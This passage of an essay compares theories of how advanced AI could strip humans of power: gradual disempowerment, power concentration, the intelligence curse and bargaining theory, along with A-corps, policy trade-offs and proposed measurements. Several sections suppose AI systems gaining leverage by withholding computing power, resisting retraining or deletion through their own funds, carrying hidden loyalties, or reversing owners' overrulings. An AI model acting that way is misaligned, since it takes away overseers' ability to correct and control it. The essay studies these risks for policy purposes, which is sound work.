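In the discussion, one of the original paper's authors gave several reasons for doubt. There may be no obviously fair way for the parties to divide the gains from an agreement. Leaders might also accept a bargain in which they are rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which their AI is free to do anything with whatever they controlled. Accepting gives a leader an advantage now, which pressures the others to accept too, including those who care about what happens afterwards. Another author pointed out that leaders often appoint bad advisers or ignore good ones, and access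 to better advice might not change that.

Davidson himself raises a verification problem. Suppose two countries want their AI systems to guarantee a treaty. Each system would need to inspect the other's code and training data for hidden instructions. But neither country would let a foreign system look, because it might report what it learned. Neither system can trust the other until one country agrees to be inspected first.

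David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote the original paper, gives the example of several small states in an arms race, each with its own AI diplomat. The diplomats might find a settlement. But the cleverest might try to gain an advantage by irrevocably committing their states to a threat, and weaker states might reject a complicated agreement for fear that it would eventually leave them powerless. In the comments on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he makes the narrower claim that even fully aligned personal AI systems won't necessarily solve such problems in people's favour. He accepts that well-aligned systems could work on better ways to cooperate, so the disagreement is about how much that work would achieve.

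He also compares humans to monkeys living in a valuable forest beside a city, where people make all the important decisions. Some of the monkeys have human representatives who sincerely argue for them, but the monkeys can't follow the negotiations and have nothing the city needs except the land. The comparison shows how honest representation could fail. However, it assumes that the monkeys don't own the city. Davidson expects the monkeys, or at least the richest of them, to keep the forest because in his picture they own the city and employ everyone who works there.

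Duvenaud repeated the argument in a later interview with Robert Wiblin. He argues that even an AI perfectly aligned with its user would not protect that person, because ordinary competition would still create a race to the bottom. He expects humans to go from essential producers to "meddlesome parasites" in an economy that machines run, though he acknowledges that research on how to respond is at an early stage.

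### Davidson's estimate and the meaning of "aligned"

Davidson accepts that all humans could lose power even if AI developers solved the technical problem of alignment, but he guesses that this is about a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He calls his notes very rough and wrote them after a couple of days' work on the paper, so his estimate is best read as a summary of his arguments about investment and coordination.

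Davidson's estimate also depends on how he sorts the possibilities. He describes another scenario, which he finds more plausible, in which AI systems don't seek power but are never quite loyal either. To stay competitive, people have to use systems that divert more than 99% of the value they create to their own aims and leave their users the rest. Most people tell themselves this is acceptable, and companies stop offering systems that would tell them otherwise. Humans in general gradually lose influence, but because the AI is misaligned, the scenario falls outside the group that Davidson considers ten times less likely.

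Kulveit thinks much of the disagreement comes from different uses of the word "aligned". If it means that an AI does what its developer wants and handles conflicts between those wants tolerably well, he believes humans could still lose power even if neither misaligned AI nor a small group takes over. If it means that AI carries out what humanity as a whole would want after careful reflection, he agrees that this could not happen. Davidson replied that even under the weaker definition he would worry much less about a gradual loss of control than about AI that seeks power.

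Whether the leader who trades away the distant future for a hundred years of wealth has an aligned AI depends on the definition. By the weaker definition he does, because the AI does what he asked and he understood the terms. Davidson suspects some misalignment must still be involved, since otherwise the leader could have left everything to an AI that would look after human interests. The paper's author replies that the leader may have had to choose between doing that and winning, and that someone who cares mostly about his own lifetime would choose to win.

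## Whether gradual disempowerment differs from power concentration

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson concludes that the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment are either power concentration, in which a few people end up giving all the orders, or misaligned takeover, in which AI systems take control because they never shared their makers' aims. Writers on AI risk had discussed misaligned takeover long before 2025. Davidson calls gradual disempowerment a useful lens on both risks but doubts that it is an important risk of its own.

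His verdict matters for policy. A government worried about a handful of AI owners might break up their companies or give everyone shares in them, but neither would help much if no shareholder controlled anything.

### Four accounts of who loses

The "intelligence curse" is the argument most similar to the bargaining argument. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare advanced AI to oil. States and companies now spend money on schools and salaries because they need capable people, and they would lose that reason if AI did the work. Drago and Laine expect companies to stop hiring junior staff first and then to automate each level above. In the stage they consider most speculative, a company's board finds that the company performs best with no human employees, including the chief executive. The board remains, so people are still in charge. Drago and Laine accordingly predict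 that the vast majority of humanity will lose power, not that everyone will.

Drago and Laine don't think incentives determine everything. They cite the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. Deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers such as Oman's built welfare states because they faced a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that the possibility of revolt would protect people from a state with advanced AI, which could detect most threats early and use drones against an uprising.

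*Extreme power concentration*, by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes a future in which a tiny number of people make all the important decisions. This could happen if AI companies supplied nearly all of a government's revenue and the government catered to them. It could also happen through a coup, which could come suddenly, while most people still had jobs. Someone might train military AI to obey one official instead of the law, or give it a secret loyalty that testers fail to detect. Even a small force can succeed. In 1967, 60 soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin). Powerful people could also use AI to mislead everyone else about what was happening.

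In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho is also mainly concerned with what people will do to each other. He predicts a fiscal bargain much like the one in bargaining theory. Automation reduces income tax revenue just as more people need welfare, so the government has to negotiate new taxes with the AI industry, which gains a say in what the government pays for. AI companies could also stop supplying a firm or a whole country, which Carvalho compares to a national strike. Or they might quietly supply a customer with slightly worse AI, which the customer would find hard to prove.

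Two of Carvalho's other predictions fit bargaining theory less well. He expects governments to finance, protect and partly direct the leading AI companies until the boundary between state and industry disappears, but a bargain needs two separate parties. He also thinks rich families might leave the market. A family that owns a car factory now pays corporate, income, payroll and consumption taxes. If it converted the factory to make robots that grew its food and cleaned its house, there would be no sales or wages to tax. The family would have no tax payments to withhold, but it would also need very little from the government except protection.

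| | Bargaining theory applied to AI | Intelligence curse | Power concentration | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who loses** | Workers, taxpayers and soldiers | Nearly everyone who lives by working | Everyone outside a small group | Eventually all humans, including politicians and owners |
| **Who gains** | Whoever can withhold AI revenue or force | States and companies that control AI | A few executives, officials or owners | No human group; AI systems and the institutions they run |
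| **What drives the change** | The state comes to need a different resource | Investment in people stops paying | Automation, deliberate power grabs and control of information | Competition to hand decisions to AI, and less reliance on humans |
| **Whether it needs misaligned AI** | No | No | No; it works best if AI obeys someone | Disputed |
| **What people would observe** | AI owners win concessions on taxes and rules | Spending on schools and welfare falls as AI revenue grows | Decisions follow the wishes of very few people | Decisions stop following anyone's wishes |

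The sharpest contrast is in the row on misalignment. 80,000 Hours point out that fear of misaligned AI could discourage someone from attempting a power grab, because the AI might turn on them. A would-be dictator needs AI that obeys him, whereas humans in general are more likely to lose control if AI obeys nobody reliably.

### What the chapter on states supports

Gradual disempowerment differs from the other entries in the table because politicians and owners lose too, though most of the evidence in Kulveit and colleagues' chapter on states concerns ordinary citizens. They cite Tilly, Levi and work on rentier states to show that states depend on their people. They add that states invested in schools because they needed educated workers, and that this helped turn autocracies such as South Korea and Taiwan into democracies after about two generations. But one of their sources on schooling,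 the political scientist Agustina Paglayan, argues that governments often built schools after internal conflict to teach obedience. A state that depends on its people may therefore try to control them instead of giving them a say.

The chapter then considers taxes, security forces and the law. On taxes, Kulveit and colleagues don't discuss whether the owners of AI profits could bargain with the state as earlier taxpayers did. Their argument therefore supports the view that wage earners would lose political voice, and is compatible with owners gaining it.

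On force, Kulveit and colleagues argue that a government can't do too much harm to the groups from which it recruits soldiers and police, that individual officers can refuse orders, and that the public can revolt as a last resort. AI could weaken all three restraints, but this would give the government more power and benefit the people who command the machines. Kulveit and colleagues also say that one reason governments would want AI systems is that, if successfully controlled, they don't build independent power bases or challenge authority. A president served by such systems would be stronger than any president today.

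Their case that politicians lose influence begins with the law. AI might draft and interpret laws so complex that people couldn't understand them without its help. Officials who wanted to review an AI system's decision might need another AI system to do it. Politicians could then end up approving laws they could neither write nor check. In the extreme version, governments remove people from important decisions because they see human judgement as a source of error or a security risk, and the state ends up serving its own survival.

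These claims have much less support. Kulveit and colleagues cite no study for their description of politicians losing power under relative disempowerment. For the extreme version, they cite only *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. No machine has ever run a state, so historians have no cases to study, and the lack of citations isn't evidence against the claims. But Tilly and Levi explain why rulers share power with their subjects, which is a different question from how rulers might lose power to their own tools. The Mamluks took power from the sultan who owned them, but they were people with their own ambitions.

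In the chapter on the economy, Kulveit and colleagues argue that owners will lose influence because companies without close human oversight will outcompete companies with it. They distinguish this from power concentration and add that some AI systems might effectively own themselves, citing an essay in which the blogger Scott Alexander imagined automated companies trading mainly with one another. Someone who accepted only the chapter on states should expect power to concentrate in whoever runs or funds the government. The conclusion that all humans will lose influence depends on the claims about competition and oversight.

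### A lens or a separate risk

Davidson reads the chapter on states in much the same way. He largely accepts that citizens would lose influence but calls the result "gradual power concentration", because he sees no reason why the people with formal authority would lose it too. He does think the mechanism is new, because the elite doesn't have to seize power as it would in a coup. It only has to let markets and competition take their course while everyone else becomes less important.

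Davidson's summary dismissed gradual disempowerment partly because he considered it less likely than an AI takeover or an AI-enabled coup. One of the paper's authors objected that the relevant question was whether gradual disempowerment was likely enough to be worth considering. Davidson agreed and qualified his wording.

The same author argued that solving alignment would not be enough, because people might not use the solution. Suppose developers know how to build a fully trustworthy AI system, but it does 30% less work for the same money. A company that used it might lose to competitors that didn't. Davidson would count the resulting disaster as misalignment, since misaligned systems would be running the economy. That describes the outcome reasonably well but is misleading about the cause. More alignment research would help only if it narrowed the 30% gap. Otherwise people would need to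 agree not to use the cheaper system, and an ordinary account of misaligned AI gives little idea of how they would reach that agreement. The author also worried that people might knowingly build AI systems that seek power, and hand power to them, even when they could build safer ones.

Another argument for treating gradual disempowerment separately is that being needed has protected people from other dangers. A commenter suggested that even fairly serious misalignment might not be catastrophic if people remained economically indispensable. A reply added that even terrible governments have mostly not killed or starved a large fraction of their citizens. The protection is far from complete, since the Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of all Cambodians while still needing people to grow rice. But if it works at all, losing it to automation would make both dictatorship and misaligned AI more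 dangerous. This is a reason to pay attention to human obsolescence, but it also brings gradual disempowerment close to what Davidson means by a lens, because the harm still comes through one of the familiar risks.

The two outcomes could also be stages of one process. 80,000 Hours sees no clean distinction between them and expects many scenarios to include some of both, since the forces that could disempower all humans could also disempower most of them and leave the rest extremely powerful. Suppose workers lose their influence after ten years, small shareholders after twenty, and the last few executives and presidents after forty. In year 25, this would look like power concentration. Gradual disempowerment adds the prediction that the executives and presidents eventually lose their influence too, which depends on whether owners can keep control of their AI as it improves.

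Part of the disagreement is about values. Davidson thinks it could be a grave mistake not to hand decisions to well-aligned AI, which might be wiser and less selfish than people and could give them more effective control over their circumstances. Kulveit and colleagues consider it an enormous loss if people can no longer direct resources towards ends they choose, even if nobody becomes poorer. Agreeing on what will happen would therefore not settle whether it counts as disempowerment. The test for political voice is whether people could get a different decision if they wanted one. Citizens who let AI write their country's budget still have political voice if they can reject the budget and get another.

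### AI systems that hold property

Bargaining theory can connect the two predictions because it doesn't require the holder of the resource to be human. Rulers have bargained with towns and monasteries, and companies have voted in Sweden's local elections. If an AI system controlled a large part of a country's computing power and could refuse to supply it, the state would have the same reason to give it influence as Henry III had to give influence to his magnates. The theory would then predict that AI systems gain political voice and that human owners lose theirs for the same reason workers do.

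The system's leverage would depend on how easily the state could replace it. Suppose an AI-run company provides services and tax revenue worth 100, and the state could recover 95 by running another copy of the same model. The formula R(1 − s) gives the company leverage of only 5. But a copy might share the original's goals and refuse for the same reason. If every available replacement were such a copy, s would fall towards zero and leverage would approach 100. A state that used several very different models would be safer.

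An AI system could withhold effort without owning anything, as a worker can. But its owner could respond by retraining or deleting it. That threat would be weaker if the system had its own money to rent computers elsewhere.

AI systems are not legal persons in the United States, so they can't own property in their own names. Idaho and Utah have passed laws denying them personhood. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that advanced robots might one day become "electronic persons", but the European Union never adopted the idea. Company law comes closer to allowing AI ownership. Wyoming and Tennessee recognise organisations that make decisions through software, although Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires directors to be human. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that a person could set up a limited liability company, bind it to follow an AI system's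 decisions and then withdraw, leaving a company with no human members. Other scholars doubt that courts would allow this.

Some legal scholars want to give AI systems a legal way to control property, mainly so that courts can hold somebody responsible for what the systems do. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, propose an "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI systems run. The human owner gives an AI manager a secure digital certificate, and the law treats an action as the company's only if it carries that certificate. The manager can give other AI systems limited permissions, such as spending up to $100. Because the company holds the money and computing power that its AI systems need, they have a reason to avoid lawsuits and to share control only with systems that have the same goals. Arbel and colleagues think the law should eventually require AI agents that deal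 with the public to act through such companies.

A human could still take all of an A-corp's assets as dividends and close it. But Arbel and colleagues suggest that the owner of a profitable A-corp might prefer to let its AI systems use some of the assets for their own goals, as a kind of salary. This is a small version of the bargain between ruler and taxpayer, since the owner gives up some control in return for willing cooperation. If many owners did the same, AI systems could direct a lot of wealth even if no legislature had granted them rights.

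Arbel and colleagues consider the objection that A-corps would speed up gradual disempowerment. They answer that without A-corps, the profits from automation would probably go to a few AI companies. They add that governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money, and that people would still be able to vote for limits on them. The point about profits is a fair reply to anyone who compares A-corps with a world without automation, but the point about voting is weaker because it assumes that votes will still be effective when the state no longer needs the voters. Kulveit and colleagues suggest almost the opposite policy, which is to restrict AI ownership of assets and participation in markets.

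A strong state could seize an A-corp's property, as Russia seized Yukos's, so owning property wouldn't by itself give an AI system much leverage. The system would have more if its computers were in several countries, or if the officials who would have to order the seizure relied on the same model for advice.

### Policies that help with one problem and not the other

Giving every citizen shares in AI companies would reduce power concentration if shareholders control the companies, the shares carry votes, and citizens can organise to use them. If AI managers make all the decisions and pay out dividends, wider ownership would spread the income but leave every shareholder without influence.

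Competition policy could even reduce power concentration while making gradual disempowerment worse. Carvalho wants regulators to return to the original purpose of American antitrust law, which was to limit private power as well as to protect consumers. Senator John Sherman, who wrote the 1890 act, warned against submitting to an "autocrat of trade". If there were more AI companies, customers could leave one that tried to coerce them. But Kulveit and colleagues think competition pushes companies to remove human oversight. If regulators split a dominant company into five, each might have less time for human review than the original had. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that a single developer would face less pressure to neglect safety, and Davidson expects concentrated power to make coordination easier. Carvalho's proposal that other democracies build their own AI systems involves a similar trade-off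 between nations.

Rules that apply to every company could reduce this conflict. If all five had to get human approval for major decisions, none would fall behind by obeying. Kulveit and colleagues support such rules but regard them mostly as stopgaps. The more a rule burdens companies, the more they gain by evading it, and countries without the rule may pull ahead.

Carvalho also proposes choosing some legislators by lot, as ancient Athens chose council members. A company would find it hard to cultivate politicians it couldn't identify in advance. These legislators would know less than professionals, but he accepts this because he expects human expertise to matter less once AI can supply it. For gradual disempowerment, this is a serious drawback, since inexperienced legislators would probably depend on AI advice even more than career politicians do.

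Redistribution protects people from poverty under any of the four accounts but, as Kulveit and colleagues warn, it also makes them more dependent on the state. Davidson suggests reducing this dependence by having the government give everyone money from taxes on AI, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. At a 5% return, a person with 400,000 invested could live on 20,000 a year without another payment from the state.

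A government that wanted to punish its critics would then have to confiscate their property, which is more conspicuous than failing to renew a benefit and easier to challenge in court. But people would still rely on the state to enforce their property rights and on the companies that paid the returns. If AI systems controlled those companies, Davidson's plan would make people dependent on those systems instead of on officials.

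Some measures would help with both problems. Drago and Laine want AI aligned with individual users, so that ordinary people have capable systems working for them. Kulveit and colleagues similarly propose AI delegates that faithfully represent people's interests. Auditors who look for hidden objectives in AI systems could discover loyalty to a company's founder, or goals that no human intended. A government could fund such work without first deciding which danger is greater.

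### Measurements that could tell the accounts apart

Some of the most obvious indicators would look the same in either case. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil supplies about 75% in Saudi Arabia. If AI companies' share of revenue rose towards the Saudi figure, citizens would be losing fiscal leverage, but we couldn't tell from this whether owners were gaining it. The same is true of a fall in labour's share of national income.

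Regulators measure how concentrated an industry is by adding the squares of the companies' market shares. Five equal companies give 5 × 0.2² = 0.20, and if two of them merge, the total rises to 0.28. Carvalho would also trace control through chains of companies. In his example, an investor buys 51% of a $100 billion company, which buys 51% of ten $10 billion companies, each of which buys 51% of ten $1 billion companies. The investor controls companies worth $300 billion but has a claim on only about $90 billion of that value. Measures like these are good at detecting hidden concentration of power among humans, but they would miss a general loss of human control, because five equal companies run entirely by AI systems would also score 0.20.

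Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how many major corporate decisions AI makes, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and how complex legislation becomes. They also suggest reporting AI's share of the economy separately from the shares of labour and capital. These figures are closer to what matters, but they can make delegation look like loss of control. Suppose AI managers make 1,000 major decisions in a year and the board reverses 40 of them. AI has made 96% of the final decisions, but if the company carried out all 40 reversals, the board was still in charge.

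Better tests would look at what happens when people disagree with AI or with each other.

| What to measure | Result if a few people hold power | Result if humans in general have lost it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether policy matches what citizens, politicians or AI owners wanted, where they disagree | It matches the wishes of owners or top officials | It matches no group's wishes |
| What happens when owners or ministers overrule an AI system | The decision changes and stays changed | The decision soon returns, or reversing it costs so much that they stop trying |
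| How AI companies use their surplus | For dividends and projects the owners chose | For computing power and projects that no owner asked for |

Comparing policy with what AI owners want would extend Gilens's method to a group that existing surveys don't cover. The comparison would be misleading if AI had shaped the owners' wishes, since policy could then match those wishes even though the AI had chosen the policy. How the surplus is used is also ambiguous evidence, because an owner may sincerely want to reinvest everything.

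Attempts to overrule AI are probably the most informative of the three, but they may become rare simply because people are satisfied with its decisions. Regulators could arrange tests in which a board reverses an important AI decision and outside auditors check months later whether the company complied and what the reversal cost. If the tests began while boards could still easily overrule their AI, the early results would provide a baseline for later ones.
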